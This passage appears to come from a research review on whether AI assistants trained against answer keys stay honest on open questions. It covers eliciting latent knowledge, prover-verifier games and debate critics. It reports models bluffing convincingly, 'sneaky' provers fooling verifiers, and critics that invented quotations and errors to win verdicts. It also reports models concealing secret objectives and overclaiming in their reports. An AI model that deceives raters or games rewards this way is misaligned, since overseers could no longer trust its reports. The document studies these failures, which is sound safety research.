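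But a reporter could instead imitate someone patient enough to check all 100 weaknesses. It would match every label and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. Similarly, in assisted judging, a hidden answer key rules out an assistant that merely predicts the rater, but not one that predicts the best-informed people who could have written the key. Such an assistant may do no harm on an open question that those people could answer well with enough effort, but it does harm on one they would get wrong.

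Christiano and colleagues also asked which kind of reporter would be easier to learn. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. This favours translation when the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows and its concepts get further from human ones, the dictionary gets longer while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor works in terms of atoms, for example, the translator needs a complicated rule to count the people in a room.

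Trainers might favour the translator over the human simulator by penalising slow answers. The human simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion, whereas the translator can look up much of what the predictor has already worked out. The penalty could fail if the training scenes need only easy human reasoning, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not rule out a training set hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

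The three described these failure cases to test whether a method would work in the worst case, not to predict what will happen. They rejected a method as soon as they could describe one possible way for it to fail, however unlikely. They thought it plausible at first sight that simple training on easy questions would produce honest answers on hard ones. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

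### A test with one category held back

Earlier in 2021, Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* had proposed testing this question by experiment. Researchers would choose a subject with known answers, withhold the answers for part of it during training, and then use them to check whether the model is honest on that part.

His example uses a language model such as GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text from data with few translations between the two. To predict French well, it must have learned something about French grammar, word meanings and tone. The trainers now teach it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They act as though they can check answers about grammar and definitions with a textbook and a dictionary, but cannot check answers about tone.

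| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | not trained |

After training, bilingual speakers grade the model's answers about tone. If the model does worse on tone than on grammar, that might only be because tone is harder. It is better to compare two models on the same category, such as grammar, where only one of them had accuracy training in it. The categories could also be different languages or reading levels, with training on school-level sentences and testing on college-level ones.

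The top row distinguishes this from an ordinary test of generalisation, because the model already uses its knowledge of tone when it predicts French text. If it answers questions about tone badly, the problem is probably in how it reports what it knows rather than in the knowledge itself.

Christiano added the middle row because he expected the experiment to fail without it. People who can't read French can't tell whether a French sentence is sad, but they can recognize the right kind of answer. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad, they can see that a translated phrase doesn't answer the question and that a claim that a particular word suggests sadness does, whether or not it is correct. Rewarding plausible answers therefore removes models that misinterpret what people are asking for. The remaining models either answer truthfully or give convincing answers without regard to truth.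 Because training has already made them answer truthfully about grammar and definitions, doing the same for tone may be the easiest thing left to learn. Trainers can make false answers even harder to sustain by asking about the same expression in several sentences and checking that the answers are consistent.

Christiano was most interested in experiments with only three to five categories, because he thought the real problem has about that many, even though machine learning usually generalises better from thousands of varied examples. People answer some questions quickly and others only after careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and some questions people never get right. An assistant trained on the first three groups has to stay honest on the last, and it has only a few steps from one group to the next to learn from,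 however many questions each group contains. A test with 1,000 similar categories would be weaker evidence of whether it can make that last step.

His main worry about the analogy was that the text language models learn from contains something close to honest answers about French, but nothing close to convincing bluffs about it. Success there might therefore not extend to subjects that no human has written about. He suggested testing a model that plays the computer game StarCraft and explains its games to people without having read anything about StarCraft. He worried less about whether the division between questions people can and can't answer resembles the division between grammar and tone, because the experiments could show what kinds of division cause trouble. He put the chance of a strong positive result with translation at perhaps 50%.

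Christiano thought that models of that generation were too weak to game their training by telling people what they wanted to hear, so any failure to be honest about tone would probably have a more ordinary cause. Even if the models succeeded, smarter ones might still game their training, and that possibility would become the main reason for pessimism.

### Is honesty one simple rule?

Honesty learned on known answers might carry over to open questions because it may be simpler to learn. An honest policy uses one rule for every question, while a policy that is honest only on questions with known answers needs two ways of answering and a way to choose between them. If learning algorithms favour simpler rules, training should favour honesty when both policies earn the same reward. Whether honesty is the simpler rule for a real model is an empirical question, and one experiment gives some support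 for the claim that it is.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. In each dialogue, the model answers a question and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the answers are wrong. They then gave the model quite different tasks, with instructions it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. None of the training dialogues had involved secret instructions. When questioned directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the retrained model's answers distinguished runs with secret instructions from runs without them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

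The same experiment also shows how easily this kind of transfer can disappear. Li and colleagues made new training sets from very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, which matched the facts but apparently not its beliefs, most of the transfer disappeared. Much of it came back when they reversed the labels. The model seems to have carried over a habit of reporting its own beliefs, which it did not learn from labels that contradicted them.

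The rater-accuracy reward depends on the answer key, not the assistant's beliefs. When the assistant is sincerely wrong, the reward therefore favours arguing against what it believes. Trainers who want honesty to transfer to open questions might do better with training questions that the assistant usually gets right. But those questions also tend to be easier, which makes them less like open questions.

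The experiment still differs considerably from assisted judging. GPT-4.1 learned from written examples rather than from a reward for verdicts, and its secret objectives came from its instructions rather than its training. It also became less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, it followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its confessions may therefore have reflected disobedience rather than honesty, although the team thought disobedience was probably not the main cause.

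### Does pretraining help beyond human knowledge?

Before this training, a language model has already read many examples of people explaining what they know, admitting doubt and correcting themselves. Trainers therefore only need to make it produce honest reports, not teach it what they are. That should take less data and be less likely to go wrong in unforeseen ways. But if pretraining has already supplied the right behaviour, the test is too easy, which was Christiano's worry about French.

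The objection is that open questions go beyond what people have written. Nobody has written an honest report on something that no human understands, so a model would have to extend the idea of honesty to such cases by itself. That is a serious problem for the vault, where the attack uses unknown physics, but much less of one for an election forecast. People have written many honest forecasts of past elections, and a good forecast of next year's would look much like them. How far honesty extends beyond familiar subjects is an empirical question, which is why Christiano wanted to test it with games that the model had never read about.

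Greater capability may not be enough to make honesty carry over to open questions, although some optimists expect stronger models to generalise better and so solve the problem. Christiano was sceptical of that expectation because in his proposed experiment the model already has the relevant ability, so a failure would show that ability isn't enough. *K-Bench* (2026) also provides evidence against it. The benchmark tested models on real requests for scientific work and recorded how often their reports claimed more than the work supported. Models overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, and the rate didn't follow overall quality. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 32.6% of assessments, while a GPT-5.6 model with almost the same overall score did so in 9.7%. Current models can therefore be very good at a task and still report on it unreliably. Because the comparison is between finished models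 with different training, it doesn't show what would happen if one developer made a single model more capable.

### Can the assistant tell which questions have keys?

Another argument for transfer is that helping with known-answer and open questions takes the same skills. The assistant has to find the relevant evidence, look for the weakest step in an argument and judge how sure it is. Training that improves these skills on solved problems should improve them on unsolved ones too. Learning a separate way to answer open questions would add complexity without earning any reward in training.

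Honesty learned on known answers may fail on open questions if the assistant can tell the two kinds of question apart and use its skills differently on each. Christiano and colleagues argued that a powerful model can probably distinguish inputs that could have appeared in its training set from those that could not. If it chooses its answers by reasoning about how to score well, it may behave quite differently on inputs that could not have appeared there. They did not measure whether this happens.

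The objection depends on three empirical premises. The first is that the assistant can recognise known-answer questions. This is easy to believe when every training question comes with a hidden story and two options, and the open questions are research proposals. The second is that it uses this ability when deciding how to answer, which doesn't follow from the first. Most people can tell a mathematics exam from a restaurant bill, for example, but they add up the numbers in the same way. The third is that something in its training, such as the approval ratings discussed above, rewards answering open questions differently.

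Trainers can also make the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. They could present resolved forecasting questions exactly as they would have looked before they resolved, and mix them with questions that are still open. If the assistant can't distinguish them and treats half of the resolved ones as open, *m* is 50% and the split policy in the earlier example loses up to 15 points of reward instead of 1.5, so training would discourage it ten times as strongly. This works much less well for questions that nobody has ever been able to settle, because there are no settled examples to mix in.

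### Does rewarding plausible answers produce honesty or better bluffing?

One objection to Christiano's middle row is that rewarding plausible answers where nobody can check them is the same approval training that Wen and colleagues found to raise approval but not correctness. Such training selects for skilled bluffing as readily as for honesty. It could also produce something in between, such as an assistant that is right most of the time but makes up convincing answers when it doesn't know.

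Wen and colleagues tested approval training alone, whereas Christiano's proposal combines it with accuracy training in the other categories. It also adds checks that get stricter until a model that bluffs has to work so hard to keep its answers consistent that telling the truth may be easier. But accuracy training doesn't automatically make a model honest either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when rewards based on automatic checks teach small models to make claims they can't support, but it does not test open-ended tasks.

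How hard it is to bluff depends on the checks. Suppose two plans for the vault are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case gives people a reason to be suspicious. To pass checks like this, a bluffer has to keep its answers consistent across many situations, including some it hasn't seen. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating would always remain, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. They couldn't determine whether cheating would be easier to learn than honesty, and they called their argument that it might be easier "very far from watertight".

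## What does an assistant learn when it is rewarded for a rater's correct verdict?

Only training runs can show whether honest reporting is easier to learn than consistent bluffing, and few so far have used the rater-accuracy reward itself. The closest experiment is B-convince, a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues with a critic of mathematics solutions.

### Knowing the verdict and getting it across

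An unexplained result in their main study prompted the experiment. In that study, a single model learned to act as both a solver and a critic that argued against the solver's work, and the critic's reward stopped rising early in training. The critic may have been unable to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, or it may have been able to do so but unable to persuade the judge.

The researchers trained only the critic and used the answer key to determine its reward. A frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. In a run called B-judge, the critic said whether each solution's final answer was correct and earned reward when it was right. In B-convince, the critic wrote to a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and earned reward when the judge was right.

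The B-judge critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on problems held out from training. The B-convince critic's reward also rose, but slowly. The researchers point out that the two rewards are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. B-judge shows that a model of this kind can learn to recognise wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the B-convince critic had learned to. Some of the slowness may arise because the B-convince reward also depends on the judge. A critic that spots a wrong solution gets no reward if the judge accepts the solution anyway, whereas B-judge always rewards a correct classification.

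Kenton and colleagues tentatively suggest two causes. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may keep its first verdict whatever the critic writes. They normally average eight independent votes from the judge. Suppose one critique leads the judge to vote correctly 60% of the time and a better one 65%. With eight votes on each, the worse critique still gets more correct votes about 32% of the time, so training often reinforces the wrong one. If the judge keeps its first verdict, the votes are the same for every critique, so training can't favor the better ones. Taking more votes would reduce the noise but wouldn't fix the second problem, so repeating B-convince with 32 votes per critique would be one way to tell the two causes apart.

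Persuading the judge may also have been harder because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Flawed reasoning sometimes ends in a correct answer, so pointing out a real mistake doesn't prove the answer wrong. A judge that finds a flaw may have to solve the problem itself, and this judge could solve only about 66% of the problems.

The researchers did not analyze in detail what the critics wrote in either run. The rise in reward could have come from better mathematics, clearer explanations, or tricks that happen to work on this judge. The reward curve doesn't show which, and these would have very different consequences on an open question.

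Still, the two runs add to the finding that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right from wrong. Critics that haven't been trained against an answer key often fail because they don't check the solution. When critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* endorsed a wrong solution, reviews of their reasoning found that they had accepted the proposer's framing in 85% to 100% of cases. Training against an answer key seems able to improve a critic's own verdicts, but the judge may not benefit as much, and the first result, from B-convince, is discouraging.

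A less noisy reward might help. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that first fits a model to records of human decisions. Given a case and an explanation, the model predicts how likely a person is to choose each option. The explainer's reward is the logarithm of *q*, the predicted probability that the person decides correctly, with a lower limit so that extreme predictions don't dominate. This is close to rewarding only the rater's accuracy, with a simulated rater.

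The logarithm gives more weight to cases where the person would almost certainly go wrong. Raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.10 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90, although the second change produces nine times as many extra correct decisions. A predicted probability also reflects small improvements that a handful of votes would miss. But the explainer now learns from a prediction of what people will do. If the response model wrongly predicts that people follow confident language, for example, training will produce confident language whether or not it helps anyone.

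### Correct answers without readable reasoning

Experiments on legibility, which is how easily a reader can tell whether a piece of reasoning is correct, provide better evidence about how training changes the text itself. An experiment at OpenAI found that accuracy does not automatically bring legibility, even though a model that solves problems properly has good reasons to write down.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They could do this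 reliably for solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports the general point. It examined models trained against answer keys on a collection of reasoning tasks. On many of the tasks, cutting the written reasoning short left the model's answer almost unchanged. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, a reward for correct answers does little to shape the reasoning. The study also measured how clear the reasoning was by testing whether a separate verifier could recover the answer from it alone. Reasoning tended to be clear after training where it had been clear enough before training, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

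*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested finished models by giving weaker ones progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning and measuring how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Across 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions, state-of-the-art open models did relatively poorly on this test. A trace can omit steps that the strong model doesn't need to write out but a weaker reader needs to see.

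### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep a large model's solutions legible by training it against a weaker checker. In their prover-verifier game, the large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a much smaller model (the verifier) scores how likely each is to be correct. The prover uses the same weights for two roles, which the researchers select by changing its prompt. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

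Training goes in rounds, and each round starts with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct one a higher score, *V*. Apart from a small term that keeps scores near zero, its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(*V* of the correct solution − *V* of the wrong one),

where σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the correct solution leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two tie, the loss is 0.69. The wrong solutions come from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, so in later rounds the verifier has seen more ways of being fooled.

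The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it on a separate half of the problems. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, and only the collection of solutions used to train the verifier changes.

They compared two main rewards for the prover. The correctness-gated reward equals the verifier's score if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one) and −2 otherwise. The relative reward subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem from the verifier's score for the solution. If the difference is positive, the prover receives it when the solution suits the role and its negative otherwise. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong.

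Suppose the prover, in its helpful role, writes four solutions whose scores average 1. For comparison, the last column gives the rater-accuracy reward, assuming the verifier accepts any solution that scores above 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Rater-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
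| Correct | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1 |

The relative reward penalizes a slightly convincing wrong solution less than an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and found that it trained better provers than the correctness-gated version.

The helpful prover's reward differs from a pure rater-accuracy reward in the last row, where the verifier rejects a wrong solution. The verdict is right, so an assistant rewarded only for rater accuracy would earn full reward. The helpful prover is penalized because its job is to solve the problem as well as to explain the solution. An assistant rewarded only for rater accuracy, like the critic in B-convince, can earn full reward by showing that somebody else's solution is wrong.

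The sneaky role departs even further because it rewards wrong verdicts, in order to supply the verifier with hard examples. The verifier also keeps learning, whereas the judge in B-convince stayed frozen. All three kinds of training signal require the researchers to know which solutions are correct, and every problem in their training set had a recorded answer.

The theorem behind the design assumes that provers can be any function. Under that assumption, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first exists exactly when the helpful prover is always right and always convinces the verifier, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Real models are far from meeting these conditions, and nothing guarantees that training finds such an equilibrium, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

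### From a model verifier to human raters

Within each round, both roles got better at convincing the verifier. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover soon found wrong solutions that scored as highly as correct ones, but in later rounds this took more training. To test whether the verifier had improved, the researchers also trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained vulnerable to some attacks for several more rounds.

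The verifier can't be too weak or too strong. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

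More surprisingly, the human contractors, who had no part in training, became more accurate and faster at checking the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. These results come from 15,983 judgements by 75 people, who each had 45 seconds per solution. The researchers assigned solutions at random and showed each person equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so the improvement can't simply reflect the prover being right more often.

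The researchers wanted one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so they left out any problem for which the 128 solutions they sampled were all correct or all incorrect. This excluded about a third of the problems in each round. The human result therefore doesn't cover problems that the prover never solves, which are the nearest thing in the dataset to open questions.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. Their flaws became more localised over the rounds, as GPT-4 still found at least one bad step in them but rated the remaining steps as increasingly sound. Contractors also became worse at judging these solutions, which would suggest that tricks learned against a small model work on people too. That result comes from a pilot study with only 10 people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that practice or fatigue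 affected it. Practice would have hidden some of the increase in difficulty, while fatigue could explain most of the decline in people's accuracy.

The same pilot tested provers that had been rewarded only for the verifier's score, not for being right. People's accuracy did not change significantly across the rounds. This suggests that the prover's reward, like the verifier's, needs to depend on the correct answer, but the pilot is too flawed to be conclusive.

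A verifier can also learn to recognise which role wrote a solution instead of whether the solution is correct. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so if the two roles adopt different styles, style alone predicts correctness. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to predict the role from the text. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the styles stayed easy to tell apart, which may be why that reward worked less well. More generally, a rater can look accurate on known-answer questions by relying on a cue unrelated to correctness, and the assistant's training can create that cue.

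The gain in legibility came with a loss of accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. They thought the true loss might be smaller, because their prover had to do its working in the same text that the verifier read. A separate model could perhaps turn the rough working into a readable explanation afterwards.

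### Separating the solving from the explaining

Two years later, Kim and Lee (2026), at KAIST in South Korea, tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

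The loss of accuracy disappeared. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same small models reached only 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. Kim and Lee caution that their ordinary prover wrote its proof without any preliminary reasoning, which may explain part of its poor result. The translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no study with human readers, so it is unknown whether people can check them more easily.

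"Faithful" here means only that the translator gives the same final answer as the solver. The translator doesn't have to describe how the solver reached that answer or mention that the solution looks doubtful. When the solver's answer is correct, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing explanation. When the answer is wrong, the penalty depends on how convincing the verifier finds the explanation compared with the average for its group of four. An explanation above the average loses points in proportion to how convincing it is, while one at or below the average loses a flat 2 points, as does one that changes the answer. On the scale Kim and Lee used, an explanation can exceed its group's average by at most about 1.7 points, so the translator always does better on a wrong solution by being somewhat convincing than by making the mistake obvious.

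They acknowledge the theoretical version of this problem in their proof. When the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators both try to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Training the verifier on such attempts protects it, but that training requires an answer key. On an open question, a translator that behaved this way would present a wrong solution as clearly as a right one, leaving the verifier to detect the error.

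A rater-accuracy reward would suit the translator's role better in this respect, because it would reinforce explanations that lead the verifier to reject a wrong solution. But the translator would then have to work out when the solver is wrong and persuade the verifier of it, which is the difficulty that slowed B-convince.

### Habits that a correct verdict rewards

Nobody has described how the critic in B-convince argued, but Kenton and colleagues examined the critic in their main debate experiment. That critic's reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, although it was prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution behaved the same way after training, so the reward had overridden the instruction.

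Some of the trained critic's objections were good, such as pointing out steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capitals. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a determined defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. They can accept this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. Lying does matter in an assistant that helps a rater, because that assistant stays in use.

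The rater-accuracy reward changes the critic's incentive on correct solutions. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and a critic attacks all 100 so effectively that the judge rejects every one. That critic would earn an average reward of 1.00 in the debate and 0.40 in B-convince. An honest critic that the judge always believed would average 0.40 in the debate and 1.00 in B-convince. Training for correct verdicts should therefore preserve the critic's habit of conceding that a solution is right, which the debate reward removed.

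On the 40 wrong solutions, the two rewards are the same, and an invented error that gets a solution rejected earns as much as a real one. The incentive to invent errors is strongest when a critic, like the model that Saunders and colleagues trained, can tell that something is wrong but can't find the mistake. If the judge rejects half of the wrong solutions when the critic admits it can't explain its doubt, and 80% when it describes a specific invented error, inventing errors raises the average reward on these solutions from 0.5 to 0.8.

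A rater that checks each claimed error would reverse the incentive to invent errors, because finding that an error wasn't there might make it trust the solution more. So what the assistant learns depends on how carefully the rater reads as well as on the answer key. Careful checking and the key both favour pointing out real errors. If the rater is careless, the assistant learns to invent errors, and the key only ensures that it does so in solutions that should be rejected.

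Ways of persuading a judge may also carry over to unseen problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their training with only a fifth of the problems. A model trained against the answer key then improved faster on the training problems but did worse on held-out ones. For a model rewarded for the judge's approval, the gap in reward between training and held-out problems also widened, but much less. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

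That comparison used approval as the reward, so it doesn't show that rewarding correct verdicts teaches tricks. But if an emphatic tone happens to help a judge reject wrong solutions during training, the assistant will probably also use it on unfamiliar problems, including ones where it can no longer identify the wrong solutions.

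## Does the learned help carry over to new subjects, new raters and free text?

The training runs described so far mostly tested assistants on new problems of the same kind as their training problems. A few studies changed the subject, the rater or the form of the help. Their test questions still had recorded answers, or scores that stood in for answers, so none of these studies measured help on an open question. But if help already gets worse with these smaller changes, it will probably be no better on open questions.

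### Trivia answers written for a listener

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models to answer trivia questions so that a listener who doesn't know the answer can tell when to believe the model's answer. It used something very close to the rater-accuracy reward, in a setting where the rater can't check anything.

The training set was 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with recorded answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote ten responses to each question and said in words how confident it was. A program then removed the answer itself from each response, and the same model, acting as the listener, decided whether to accept the answer. The listener mostly had to go by tone, detail and stated confidence.

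The researchers then ranked the outcomes. Correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Correct answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-ranked of two answers to the same question. Under the rater-accuracy reward, the top rank would earn 1 and both lower ranks would earn 0, but the researchers considered a false acceptance worse than a false rejection.

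As in the prover-verifier game, training against a model helped people. Five people judged answers to 100 other trivia questions, and the researchers told them the answers came from a teammate in a game. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew. People accepted 32 wrong answers among the remaining 79 from the untrained model, and 17 among the remaining 78 from the trained model. They rejected 6 correct answers from the untrained model and 7 from the trained one. These counts imply that people's verdicts were right on 52% of answers before training and 69% after it. The sample is small, but the drop in the number of wrong answers accepted was statistically significant.

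Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their trained model on a new subject using TruthfulQA, without further training. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a conspiracy theory, folk belief or other popular misconception. Automatic judges rated 55% of the trained model's answers as truthful, compared with 27% of the original model's and 39% of those from a third version, which had learned only to prefer correct answers and had no listener. On most trivia questions, the true answer is also the one people expect to hear, so a model could have learned to give either. TruthfulQA separates the two, so a model that had learned to repeat popular beliefs should have done badly on it.

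Some of the improvement came from replies such as "I don't know", which avoid saying anything false but give the listener no information. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%, so refusals can explain at most about 10 of the 28 points. The training examples contained no refusals, yet on held-out trivia questions the trained model gave no usable answer 25% of the time, up from under 1%. It did this mainly on questions that the original model tended to get wrong. It had apparently learned something more general than the phrases in its training data. This is encouraging for open questions, where "I don't know" will often be the right answer.

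The test questions are still very different from open questions. Each asks for a single fact that the model either knows or doesn't, whereas an assistant judging a research proposal may have a long argument that seems sound but is wrong. Like the rater-accuracy reward, the ranking also didn't penalise invented support for a correct answer. Before training, the models often made up personal memories as support, such as having seen a film at the cinema.

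### Paragraphs that say how sure the reader should be

Rewarding correct verdicts can teach overconfidence if the rater simply follows the assistant, as in the earlier example of an assistant that is 70% sure. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoided this by rewarding the reader's probabilities instead of a verdict. The assistant writes a paragraph on a topic. The reader then gets a question about that topic and gives a probability to each possible answer. If *f(y)* is the probability that the reader gave to the recorded answer, the assistant's reward is

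R = log *f(y)*.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the assistant is right 70% of the time at its current level of confidence. If its paragraph leads the reader to assign 70% to its answer, the average reward is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or −0.61. If it claims near-certainty and the reader goes to 99%, the average drops to −1.39, because the penalty for each mistake is so large. If it hedges until the reader is at 50%, the average is −0.69. The assistant earns the highest average reward by conveying confidence that exactly matches its accuracy. A reward with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

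Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, another small model, in two steps. To prepare the training data, they turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph and had Llama write many paragraphs for each request. A stronger model combined these into one summary, with each claim's stated confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. They first trained Llama to write such summaries directly. They then improved its summaries through reinforcement learning with the reward above, using small models in place of the reader.

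They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to accurate probabilities. For example, answers that readers give a 60% chance of being correct should be correct 60% of the time. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the trained model's readers were much better calibrated than readers of the same model trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held on three sets of questions that the model had not trained on, which came from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, science exams and biomedical experts.

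Biographies were a bigger change, because the model wrote free text rather than answering a particular question. Band and colleagues asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, split the paragraphs into separate claims and had a model check each claim against Wikipedia. In one example, the trained model gave 75% confidence to the claim that a racing-car designer had worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he had designed cars for three other teams. Across all the biographies, its claims were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the model trained for factual accuracy.

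The gain in accuracy should be discounted somewhat, because Band and colleagues attribute part of it to the calibrated models making less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In the trivia tasks, a vague paragraph lowers the assistant's reward because the reader can't answer the question from it. No question follows a biography, so vagueness there isn't penalized. Open questions often call for this kind of free text, and an assistant could look well calibrated on them while telling the rater very little.

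There is still fairly good reason to expect calibration to carry over better than accuracy. In the first training step, the confidence came from how much the model's paragraphs agreed with each other, which researchers can measure even on questions without known answers. Calibration also seems to need less knowledge than accuracy does, because the trained Llama model left readers about as well calibrated as versions of GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 knew far more.

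But agreement reveals a model's doubt only when its claims vary from one paragraph to the next. A model that had read only physics from 1850 would presumably mention the luminiferous aether in nearly every paragraph, and the method would teach it to do so with high confidence. Such systematic errors are most worrying on questions that nobody has settled. Neither the four question sets nor the biographies test for them specifically, though training against the answer key would correct them wherever the key is right.

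Calibration also depends on the reader. If one person takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same paragraph can be calibrated for the first and misleading for the second. The close match between people and simulated readers on TriviaQA suggests that this problem is manageable, at least when the text gives numbers. But the researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew. A real rater would combine the assistant's confidence with their own evidence, and the study doesn't show how well that works.

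### Critics on unfamiliar and harder problems

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether help with reasoning, rather than with trivia, carries over. A frozen solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic judges whether it is right and suggests corrections, and the solver writes a revised solution. The solver is in effect the rater, and its revised answer is the verdict.

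Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic based only on whether the solver's answers were correct. These critics were poor at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Depending on the exact reward, they either encouraged the solver to keep its answers, including wrong ones, or pushed it to change correct ones. The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earned reward when its judgement of the solution matched the answer key, much like the B-judge critic described earlier. In the second, it also earned reward when the solver's revised answer was correct.

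The critic trained on competition problems (MATH), grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). Its training solutions contained the solver's own mistakes. A critic trained on planted bugs would also have to generalize to the mistakes that models make, which may differ. Xi and colleagues then tested the critic on two sets it had not seen, SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems) and TheoremQA (university-level mathematics, physics, engineering and finance). The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both solver and critic. The last column gives the share of the solver's wrong answers that the trained critic removed, net of any new ones.

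| Test problems | In training? | Solver alone | With a critic that imitated examples | With the trained critic | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | yes | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 23% |
| GSM8K | yes | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 50% |
| AQuA | yes | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 6% |
| SVAMP | no | 80.3% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 48% |
| TheoremQA | no | 19.4% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 2% |

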